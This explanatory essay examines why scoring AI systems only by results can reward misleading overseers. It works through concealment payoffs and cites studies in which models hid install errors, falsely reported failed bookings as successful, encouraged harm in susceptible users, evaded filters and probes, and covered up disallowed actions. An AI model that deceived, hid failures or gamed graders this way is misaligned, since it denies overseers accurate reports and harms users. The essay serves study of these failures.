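# Why judging AI systems only by results can lead them to mislead their overseers together

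## What does it mean to judge an AI only by its results?

Outcome-only evaluation means scoring an AI system by the measured results of its actions, without understanding how it produced them. AI developers already use it a good deal in training, and some researchers expect people to depend on it more as AI systems take on work that nobody can follow. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, has done the most to set out the argument that this is dangerous. He argues that scoring by results favours systems that make their results look good over those that achieve good results, and that when people score many systems this way, all of them may benefit from maintaining the same false impression.

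Suppose a saver hands her pension to an AI investment adviser. The adviser buys and sells all day, for reasons that would take her weeks to check, so she looks at the balance on her screen instead. If it has gone up by the end of the year, she gives the adviser a good rating. This usually works well enough. But she would give the same rating whether the balance rose because the adviser invested well, because it bought something at a price that nobody has tested by trying to sell it, or, in an extreme case, because it altered the display.

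The saver here is the overseer, the person on whose behalf someone scores and corrects the system. She is also the scorer, meaning whatever assigns the score. Different parties often fill these two roles, since a bank might have a program or another AI model rate the adviser for her. The balance is the measured outcome, as opposed to what she actually owns.

### How a score shapes a system

A score given in training changes the AI system itself, whereas a customer's rating may affect only whether she renews a subscription. The usual training technique is reinforcement learning, which Christiano (2023) describes as a loop in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. The system proposes actions, and people carry them out, measure what happens, and decide how much they like the measured result. They then adjust the system so that it proposes actions with a higher expected score. This score,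 called the reward, is only a number that training adjusts the system to increase.

Language models are the technology behind chatbots and most current AI agents, which are systems that take many steps on their own to complete a task. For these models, the loop usually runs on batches of attempts. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the model receives a question and produces several candidate answers. A program called a verifier checks each answer and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely.

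The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using sixteen attempts per question. Each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the sixteen, divided by their standard deviation. If four attempts score 1 and twelve score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards attempts with positive weights and away from the rest, with limits on how far one update can go. The weights depend only on the rewards, not on how the model reached an answer or whether the verifier scored it correctly. If one of the four successes were a wrong answer that the verifier had accepted by mistake, it would get the same +1.73, and training would make similar answers more likely.

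A scoring method creates an "incentive" to mislead when misleading attempts would score better than honest ones, so that training would make them more common if the model made any. Such an incentive can exist even if the model doesn't know about the reward, and it doesn't mean that the model will make misleading attempts.

### Results, steps and forecasts

The saver could score the adviser's trades and the reasoning behind each one instead of the balance. Or the adviser could propose each trade in advance, and she could score it on whether she expects it to be wise. She would keep that score however the market moved afterwards. Both are forms of process-based evaluation, which scores the steps or the plan by whether they make sense to the judge, regardless of the results.

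Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an AI research organisation, illustrated the contrast in 2022 with a similar business adviser. An adviser trained on outcomes learns to choose the trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight, while one trained on process learns to choose those that look good in advance to a supervisor, who may use other AI tools to examine them. People also rely on process outside AI. Engineers had no record of similar telescopes to draw on, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. The two approaches can also be combined. For example, a supervisor might approve several plans as sensible and then choose among them by predicted returns.

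In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method in which the overseer rewards an action for how useful the overseer expects it to be in the future. The approval cannot depend on observing what the action led to, because the system would then be earning reward for measured results again.

Scoring the steps is also difficult, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked models' written reasoning during training that scored only results. On tasks where the reasoning ended up neither easy to verify nor important to the answer, models trained without written reasoning improved about as much as models trained with it. A judge who read the reasoning on those tasks would have learned little about how the models reached their answers.

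### Why developers turn to results

People may judge AI systems only by results because, as Christiano stresses, they will not understand the work. His talk imagines a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres and write most code, each having seen far more data about its domain than any person has. The less people understand such a domain, he argues, the more they will fall back on doing what the AI recommends and seeing what happens. Similarly, someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does, not at how it makes decisions. But when a listener objected, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each deployment. Part of the pressure to judge by results therefore comes from the cost of understanding the systems.

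Results are easy to check, at least for some tasks. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a paper on agents that search for information to answer hard questions, reports that developers commonly train such agents on outcome rewards alone, for efficiency and scale. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. An agent that reaches the right answer by taking a shortcut or inventing part of its evidence gets the same reward as an agent that did the research. Scoring the steps would catch some of this, but someone has to write or grade the steps, and DeepSeek cites the burden of human-annotated reasoning as one reason for not using it.

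A more ambitious reason is that a system scored on results can find methods no person would have thought of. Christiano acknowledged that approval gives this up, in the essay reproduced as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. A chess program should make good moves, not moves its overseer thinks are good, and a program that acts only on approval can play no better than the weaker of itself and its overseer. The standard example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by predicting how well they would work would have marked it down.

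DeepSeek took the same approach with language models. It trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting them in the required format. DeepSeek left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's average score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is good evidence that scoring results can be enough for a very large gain. However, the figures compare the model only with its earlier self, so they don't show how well it would have done if DeepSeek had scored its steps.

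Farquhar and colleagues point out that rewarding Move 37 was safe because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The move is a less reassuring precedent for tasks where the measure might be wrong. In those tasks, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery, or it could be a bad strategy that scores well only because the measure is wrong, and people generally cannot tell which.

Some work can't be scored by its results when it is finished, because the outcomes arrive decades later or never. In a 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun give the examples of the long-term effects of vaccines, policy questions and theoretical research. They argue that process-based systems have the advantage there, but they also expect strong pressure to train systems on outcomes, because optimising a whole system for one measure nearly always improves that measure. In computer vision and language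 processing, systems trained this way displaced earlier ones built from parts that people understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was still unclear which approach would win.

### Automatic checks in current training

Since then, training on results has grown quickly. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called reinforcement learning from automatically verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025). In early 2026, Barber and Denain of the research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the firms that supply them with training tasks. They describe these tasks, and the simulated workplaces, or environments, in which models attempt them, as central to how the leading developers train. Each task comes with a grader, typically automatic, which might run tests on a program the model has repaired or compare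 a finished spreadsheet with a reference solution. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Mathematics and programming tasks came first, but office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was growing fast.

Later reports are consistent with this. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) attributes models' strength in particular fields to rewards from unit tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics and task-completion signals for agents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used rules and test cases where an answer was easy to verify. Where it was hard to verify, the company had the same network it was training grade the attempts against written rubrics, and trained its grading along with its other abilities.

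Even so, developers don't train frontier models on outcomes alone. A rubric can cover the steps as well as the result. Developers also still use human preferences and safety rules, which can apply to all of the work or only part of it. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone but checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content.

### The argument as four claims

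The case against outcome-only evaluation is a chain, and its links need separate evidence:

1. People and instruments measure the results of an AI system's work imperfectly.
2. Scoring those measurements rewards false appearances as well as real success.
3. Systems trained on such scores act on that reward, and mislead when misleading pays.
4. Several systems do so together, so that reports which ought to check one another support the same false picture.

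Few people dispute that measurements are imperfect, and those who build training tasks treat the flawed rewards that result as a practical problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of a good task is resistance to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They said this even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching results by unintended methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

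It is much less certain what a system learns from such rewards. Developers can give a low score to a system they catch misbehaving, but Christiano said the system may then learn either not to misbehave or to avoid only the misbehaviour that people are likely to detect. It was unclear to him which way training would go. Even if one system learns to mislead people, others may not. He noted that in a world full of AI systems, a single bad one is generally not a serious problem, because others would oppose it or flag it to people. The danger he had in mind requires many systems to fail at once. He put the probability of the talk's conclusions at "tens of percent" and did not call them very likely.

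AI systems jointly mislead an overseer when two or more of them maintain a false impression for that overseer, whether or not they communicate. Systems can have an incentive to mislead without acting on it, and a hundred systems can each mislead their own overseers without doing so jointly.

The strength of the argument depends on the gap between the measured outcome and the real one, and for some results that gap is very small. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can hardly earn the reward without proving the statement. The checker could still have a fault, or the formal statement might not quite capture the question people meant to ask. *VeriGate* (2026) states that outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game when the verifier is trustworthy, but that learned models which score reasoning steps are open to reward hacking. Because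 of that risk, DeepSeek didn't use learned models to score either outcomes or steps when training R1-Zero. The gap is larger for software tests, because a program can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody included. It is larger still for an expense report or a set of slides, and the market for training tasks has been moving towards this sort of office work.

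## Why does scoring by results reward looking good?

An overseer wants the world to be in a good state, but she can only score what she observes of it. If the saver with the AI adviser couldn't tell tampering with her display from good investing, she would reward both equally.

Let s be everything that happened, G(s) how good it was for the overseer, and O(s) the part she observed. Her score can depend only on O(s). If two courses of events, s and s′, look the same to her, so that O(s) = O(s′), she gives them the same score, even if G(s) is much higher than G(s′). Researchers call this condition, in which the scorer sees only part of what happened, partial observability.

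Scoring by results can reward looking good even when nobody plans a deception. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment that used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it was holding the ball. Its supervisors mistook this for a successful grasp and rewarded it.

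### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an AI agent attempts a task and succeeds with probability 0.6. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it admits failure. It can also conceal a failure by reporting success. The overseer discovers a concealed failure with probability d and gives it a score of −p. Otherwise, the report looks like any other success and scores 1.

Once the agent has failed, admitting it scores 0. Concealing it scores 1 with probability 1 − d and −p with probability d, so the expected score is:

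(1 − d) − dp = 1 − d(1 + p)

This is above 0 whenever d < 1/(1 + p). With a penalty of p = 4, concealment raises the expected score if the overseer discovers fewer than one in five concealed failures.

If the overseer discovers one in ten concealed failures, each has an expected score of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An agent that always admits failure averages 0.6 per task, while one that always conceals it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training on these scores favours the second agent, although both succeed equally often. The overseer would think the second agent succeeded 96% of the time, because she would miss nine-tenths of its failures.

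Concealment also weakens the reward for doing the work. An honest agent gains a full point by turning a failure into a real success, but a concealing agent gains only half a point. In general, the concealing agent gains d(1 + p). If the overseer never discovers anything, that gain is zero, and the agent scores the same whether or not it does the work.

The overseer can lower the threshold by raising the penalty. A penalty of 9 lowers it to 0.1, and a penalty of 99 lowers it to 0.01. With no penalty, the agent scores better by concealing a failure than by admitting it, unless she is certain to discover the concealment. But no penalty helps if she discovers nothing, and a large one can discourage honest reports of success if she makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly accuses the agent of concealment in 2% of its real successes. With a penalty of 99, the expected score for truthfully reporting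 a success is 0.98 − 0.02 × 99 = −1, so the agent would score better by saying it had failed. She can instead raise d, which makes concealment less attractive at any penalty, including zero. But that requires inspection, and people judge by results partly to avoid the work of inspecting.

The formula includes the chance of discovery but not the harm done. Suppose the agent sometimes misformats a table, which the overseer would notice half the time, and sometimes loses a client's savings in a way she would notice only 5% of the time. With a penalty of 4, concealing the bad table has an expected score of −1.5 and concealing the lost savings +0.75. The agent therefore scores best by confessing the trivial failure and hiding the serious one. The overseer could set a higher penalty for serious failures, but she can only apply it to those she discovers, so in this case it would have to exceed 19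 before confession scored better.

These sums show only which behaviour scores higher. Whether real models learn to conceal failures is an empirical question.

### What the overseer believes she got

In the example, the overseer either discovers a failure or takes the report at face value. Often, though, she will have some evidence and form a view about what probably happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on human feedback favours in that situation.

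In one model, a person compares two records of an AI system's work and picks one. The better a record looks compared with the other, the more likely the person is to pick it. The training method then treats these choices as judgements of what really happened, although the person saw only part of it.

Lang and colleagues call G(s) the return, meaning the total value of a course of events to the person. The person sees O(s) and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The average return of these courses of events, weighted by their probabilities, is the return the person believes was achieved, G_obs(s). A policy is a rule for how the system acts. Its average true return is J, and its average believed return is J_obs. With enough comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, even if another has a higher J.

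The person can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is G_obs − G where that is positive, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs where that is positive, and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the person overrates it more.
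- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. It corrects the person's doubts, but at the cost of a worse result.

Overjustification is less intuitive because the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving the adviser no time to discuss what to do next. They call a system "deceptive" if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive.

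### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 to that value, and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one leaves no trace. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts an additional amount, which is 1 in this case.

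If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the driver, or it may have hidden a failure. Suppose the user thinks these are equally likely. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure has a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so she values this log at their average, −2. A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although the hidden one is worse for her.

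If the installation succeeds half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows:

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return (J) | Believed return (J_obs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An assistant that shows its errors would be best for the user, but training favours one that hides them. Hiding errors in this way is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimation error here is 1.5.

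Here, the user's suspicion can deter the assistant from hiding errors, as discovery did in the earlier example. Hiding errors stops being advantageous only when the user values a silent log at less than −4, which requires her to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that it conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues ran simulations varying the user's suspicion and her dislike of hidden errors. The trained assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. The simulated user was a program that followed their model, so the result checks the mathematics but is not evidence about how people read logs.

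Making the user more suspicious doesn't always help, because she will also distrust a silent log when the assistant has nothing to hide. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the user would value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has an average return of −2.5, which she would judge correctly. Training therefore favours overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt proves that it isn't hiding anything.

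Too much trust in a silent log causes a different problem. In the paper's second example, the log is silent when the NumPy package installs successfully. If the user is 90% sure that silence means success, and the installation works half the time, training favours an assistant that doesn't try to install NumPy at all.

### What the theorem proves

Lang and colleagues proved that these two failures cover every case in their model. Suppose training favours a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy has a lower J_obs. Then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy.

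For any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. In the first CUDA case, hiding errors raises the believed return by 1 and lowers the true return by 0.5, so the difference grows by 1.5, which equals the increase in overestimation.

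The theorem assumes that a given course of events always produces the same observation, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose between records according to the average return they expect. People may hold any beliefs, however mistaken. Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate average returns or form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. They consider their assumption about choices optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. The theorem doesn't establish how often training will favour the wrong policy or how much harm that would do. It follows almost directly from its definitions and assumptions, and the case that misleading policies can win depends more on the examples.

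Lang and colleagues show that people can't always avoid the problem by choosing between records more cleverly. In one of their examples, two outcomes look identical, and aiming for the better one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If people prefer how the identical pair looks, the AI learns to aim for the worse of the two, because doing so never leads to the third outcome. If they prefer how the third outcome looks, the AI learns to aim for that, so neither preference leads it to the best action.

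The gap disappears if the person knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about the probabilities. J_obs then equals J, even if the person observes nothing. A user who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would be certain that a silent log meant failure, and would value it at −5, its true return. Lang and colleagues call this condition unrealistic, but it shows that missing observations cause harm when the overseer also doesn't know how the system works. An overseer who judges only by results usually lacks both the observations and that knowledge.

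### Correcting for mistaken beliefs

If a trainer knew what people believed when they gave feedback, the training method could account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which standard training had chosen the wrong policy. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the assistant kept hiding CUDA errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her choices can't show how much she values each kind of success. Several accounts of what she wants fit her feedback equally well, and under some of them hiding errors is the right thing to do.

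*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a more realistic version, in which people have beliefs about a limited number of features rather than everything that happened. For example, a code reviewer might care whether code is valid, simple, and free of syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. Suppose she rates four pieces of code and notices no vulnerabilities, although one piece has one. Her ratings then contain no information about how she feels about vulnerabilities, so a system could conclude that she likes them without contradicting her feedback.

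Suppose she also rates a fifth piece, which she believes is just like the one she misjudged except that it has a vulnerability. The difference between the two ratings shows how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. She still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in the piece she misjudged, but a trainer who knows what she believed can work out that she would have objected to it.

This works only if the trainer knows what the reviewer believed about each piece of code, and her beliefs vary enough across the pieces to separate the features that matter. Lang and Forré show that the trainer's model of her beliefs need not match them exactly, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building this model from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps after prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this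 idea speculative and did not test it. An AI model can imitate a person's mistakes in its answers without making the same mistakes internally.

### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Christiano makes the argument about more capable systems using a hypothetical AI as a benchmark that a safe design would have to compete with. The AI searches through long sequences of actions, predicts what people would observe after each, and chooses the sequences that people would score highest. It learns to predict the scores by showing people the sequences that look most promising. He argues that faithfully pursuing high scores in this way would lead to bad outcomes.

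Once people can no longer follow the system's reasons, they can judge only appearances. Christiano expects appearances to be much easier to improve than the world, because what reaches the sensors is less constrained. The saver's adviser has to find a million dollars of profit to make her a million dollars richer, but only has to change a few digits to make her screen show the same gain. A weak system may not know how to change them, so it invests. A stronger system can do either, and the honest option scores no higher. Christiano points out that a search for high-scoring actions is also a search for tampering that people won't detect, such as helping an outside attacker corrupt a sensor.

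Choosing the best-looking plan from a larger set widens the gap between how good the chosen plan looks and how good it is. Suppose that the real values of possible plans and the errors in how good they look are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer picks the plan that looks best. Out of ten plans, the winner looks about 2.2 better than average and is really about 1.1 better. Out of a thousand, it looks about 4.6 better and is really about 2.3 better. The gap roughly doubles, but so does the real benefit, so she still gains from a wider search.

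If appearances are easier to change than reality, the errors will vary more than the real values. Suppose they vary three times as much. The best-looking of a thousand plans then looks about 10 better than average but is only about 1 better. Even then, the real value falls only if making a plan look good makes its real results worse, for example because the system puts its effort into concealment or causes damage by tampering.

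This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Ngo and colleagues state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law applies to any imperfect measure, including exam results and sales targets. Christiano's argument concerns a kind of measure that is particularly vulnerable, because it depends on what the overseer can see and the system being scored can change what she sees.

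More capable systems may also be better at judging when they can get away with misleading people. Ngo and colleagues describe policies that behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws only where they predict that nobody will notice. If the overseer would discover 30% of concealed failures overall, which is above the 20% threshold, the earlier agent with a 60% success rate and a penalty of 4 would average only 0.4 by concealing every failure. But the 30% might be an average of two equally common kinds of failure, one that she would discover 55% of the time and another that she would discover 5% of the time. An agent that can tell them apart and conceals only the second kind averages 0.75, which is more than the honest agent's 0.6.

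The gap need not widen if the overseer's ability to check improves as quickly as the system's ability to mislead. Christiano has argued this against more pessimistic researchers, asking why an AI system that makes plans should gain abilities that an AI supervisor trained on the same data would lack. In the example, this depends on whether better supervision keeps d above the threshold for the hardest failures to find.

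## Do systems trained on results learn to mislead their graders?

Language models have learned to mislead their graders in experiments where nobody set out to teach them to. The best evidence from human graders comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after training. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward, because asking a person to judge every answer would cost too much.

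Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model read a passage several thousand words long, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could check graders' judgments on both tasks because readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

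For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, graders checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the full set. This rule agreed with human graders (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other (0.63).

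Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Graders' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
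|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. With the task-specific reward, graders did worse than chance after training. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

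The earlier calculations about concealment treated the chance of discovery, d, as fixed, but it may fall during training. With the task-specific reward, graders caught 59% of wrong answers before training and only 35% afterwards. If the penalty for a discovered concealment is 1, concealing a failure scores better than admitting it whenever d is below 50%. The same fall in d would therefore make concealment score better than admission.

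The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so graders had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made its mistake easy to find.

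Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled graders far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The experiment used small models, strict time limits and yes-or-no judgements, so the exact rates may not apply to a careful expert or a current system. It also doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong. They may have learned to argue well for whatever answer they had chosen. That would still count as deceptive under Lang and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require intent.

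Methods that detect deliberately planted deception may miss the kind that ordinary training produces. Researchers had previously built a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour, and tested it on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

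### Learning which users to mislead

The models in that experiment had no information about the individuals who would grade them, so they could learn only what persuades people on average. A chatbot rated by its own users also has information about the person grading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training.

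In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. In training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book. This resembles the earlier example of the assistant that hides CUDA errors, except that here a language model was trained and learned the behaviour.

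In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. It learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues found that this still happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

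Such selective behaviour is easy to miss. If a chatbot misbehaves with 2% of users, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. They argue that training can produce the behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it, and the 2% result supports this. The model almost always behaved well at first, but it developed the bad behaviour on its own within a few rounds of training. The behaviour then carried over to new topics in the same setting, and often to different settings. Training had similar effects on models up to about three times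 as large.

### When graders catch a deception

A developer who discovers such behaviour can penalise it. As Christiano described, the system then learns either to stop misbehaving or only to avoid getting caught.

The scores alone can sometimes determine whether training favours honesty or deception. As the earlier calculations showed, an agent that hides only the failures its graders would miss can outscore an honest one, even when the penalty makes lying about every failure a bad strategy.

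If the graders would catch every concealed failure, the selective agent never conceals anything and behaves exactly like the honest one throughout training. Both get the same score, so training favours neither, and what the system does later, when someone less careful is checking, depends on how it generalises.

Christiano listed deceptions ranging from flattering people, to writing code that exploits simple tests and falsifying logs, to compromising a server so that nobody can investigate, but he didn't expect systems to progress steadily from the small ones to the large ones. People would eventually catch most of these deceptions and check more closely, so a half-hearted deception is a mistake even for a system that aims only for a high score. He thought a system would probably make some of the smaller mistakes, learn that people were checking more closely, and only then reach the fork.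 A record of small deceptions followed by good behaviour would fit either branch.

Williams and colleagues had a second AI model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model was less likely to flag. Most versions of this filter only withheld the reward for flagged conversations, though one also trained the chatbot against them, so the result mostly shows the effect of a missing reward rather than a heavy penalty. As in the earlier sums, training favoured the behaviour that the checker let through.

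Filters reduced harmful behaviour in many of the other tests, though none worked reliably. Mixing in ordinary safety training data was less effective. Even when it made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful but looked safer on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

One reason filters work less well than hoped is that a behaviour can have several sources in the training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. They traced several unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different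 model's removed the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. The rest of the data was apparently enough to pass the trait on. The study bears on the fork only indirectly, because it involved imitation rather than training on results, but it suggests that developers need to supply good examples as well as remove bad ones.

There is also evidence that training can reduce deception rather than teach models to hide it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures they targeted. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to audits using longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. If training had taught the models only to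 avoid what one benchmark detects, they should have done worse on the other tests. However, audits and benchmarks count only the deceptions they can detect, and Chen and colleagues limited their claims to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have tried, outside experiments, to cover up disallowed actions. Such attempts show that a system can act to avoid discovery, but they don't show that penalties taught it to. It might have learned this from stories about people who hide their mistakes, or from tasks where a tidy report scored well. OpenAI's finding that its training had sometimes rewarded unintended methods makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for any particular case.

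What models write is also becoming less useful for telling the two outcomes apart. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If developers penalise bad plans they read in a model's reasoning, the same two outcomes are possible again, because the model might drop the plan or only stop writing it down.

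Christiano said in 2023 that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance. Nearly four years later, there is good evidence that flawed scores can teach models to mislead, but much less evidence about what penalties teach them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that discussion of why traits become more or less common during training still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. Such measurements could show, for example, whether a penalty reduces deception overall or mainly the deception that graders notice.

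### Does a system want its reward?

The experiments don't show that a system "cares about" its score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reward shapes a system's behaviour without automatically becoming its goal. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would rather get the reward and skip the pizza. Turner claims that training on reward doesn't generally produce such a system.

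His argument starts from what reward does in training. In the DeepSeek procedure described earlier, a high reward only makes whatever produced a successful attempt more likely to occur again. The model doesn't receive the reward as a prize, and the procedure doesn't require it to have any concept of reward. If an interest in mathematics produced the successful attempts, training could strengthen that interest.

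Training can strengthen only what a system tries, which is a serious difficulty for the argument that systems will tamper with measurements because tampering scores best. Altering the saver's display might earn her investment adviser a higher score than any trade could, but if the adviser never tries it in training, no reward strengthens it. An adviser trained on millions of ordinary trades might end up with good and bad trading habits and no inclination to alter the display, even if it could.

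The objection also applies to systems that do exploit flaws in their scores. A model that writes code to fit the tests may have learned a bad way of programming, but it needn't care whether anyone records the score or try to stop people from correcting it. Williams and colleagues cite one attempt to produce worse behavior, in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks designed to lead from flattery to tampering with the reward. The models did tamper, but only very rarely.

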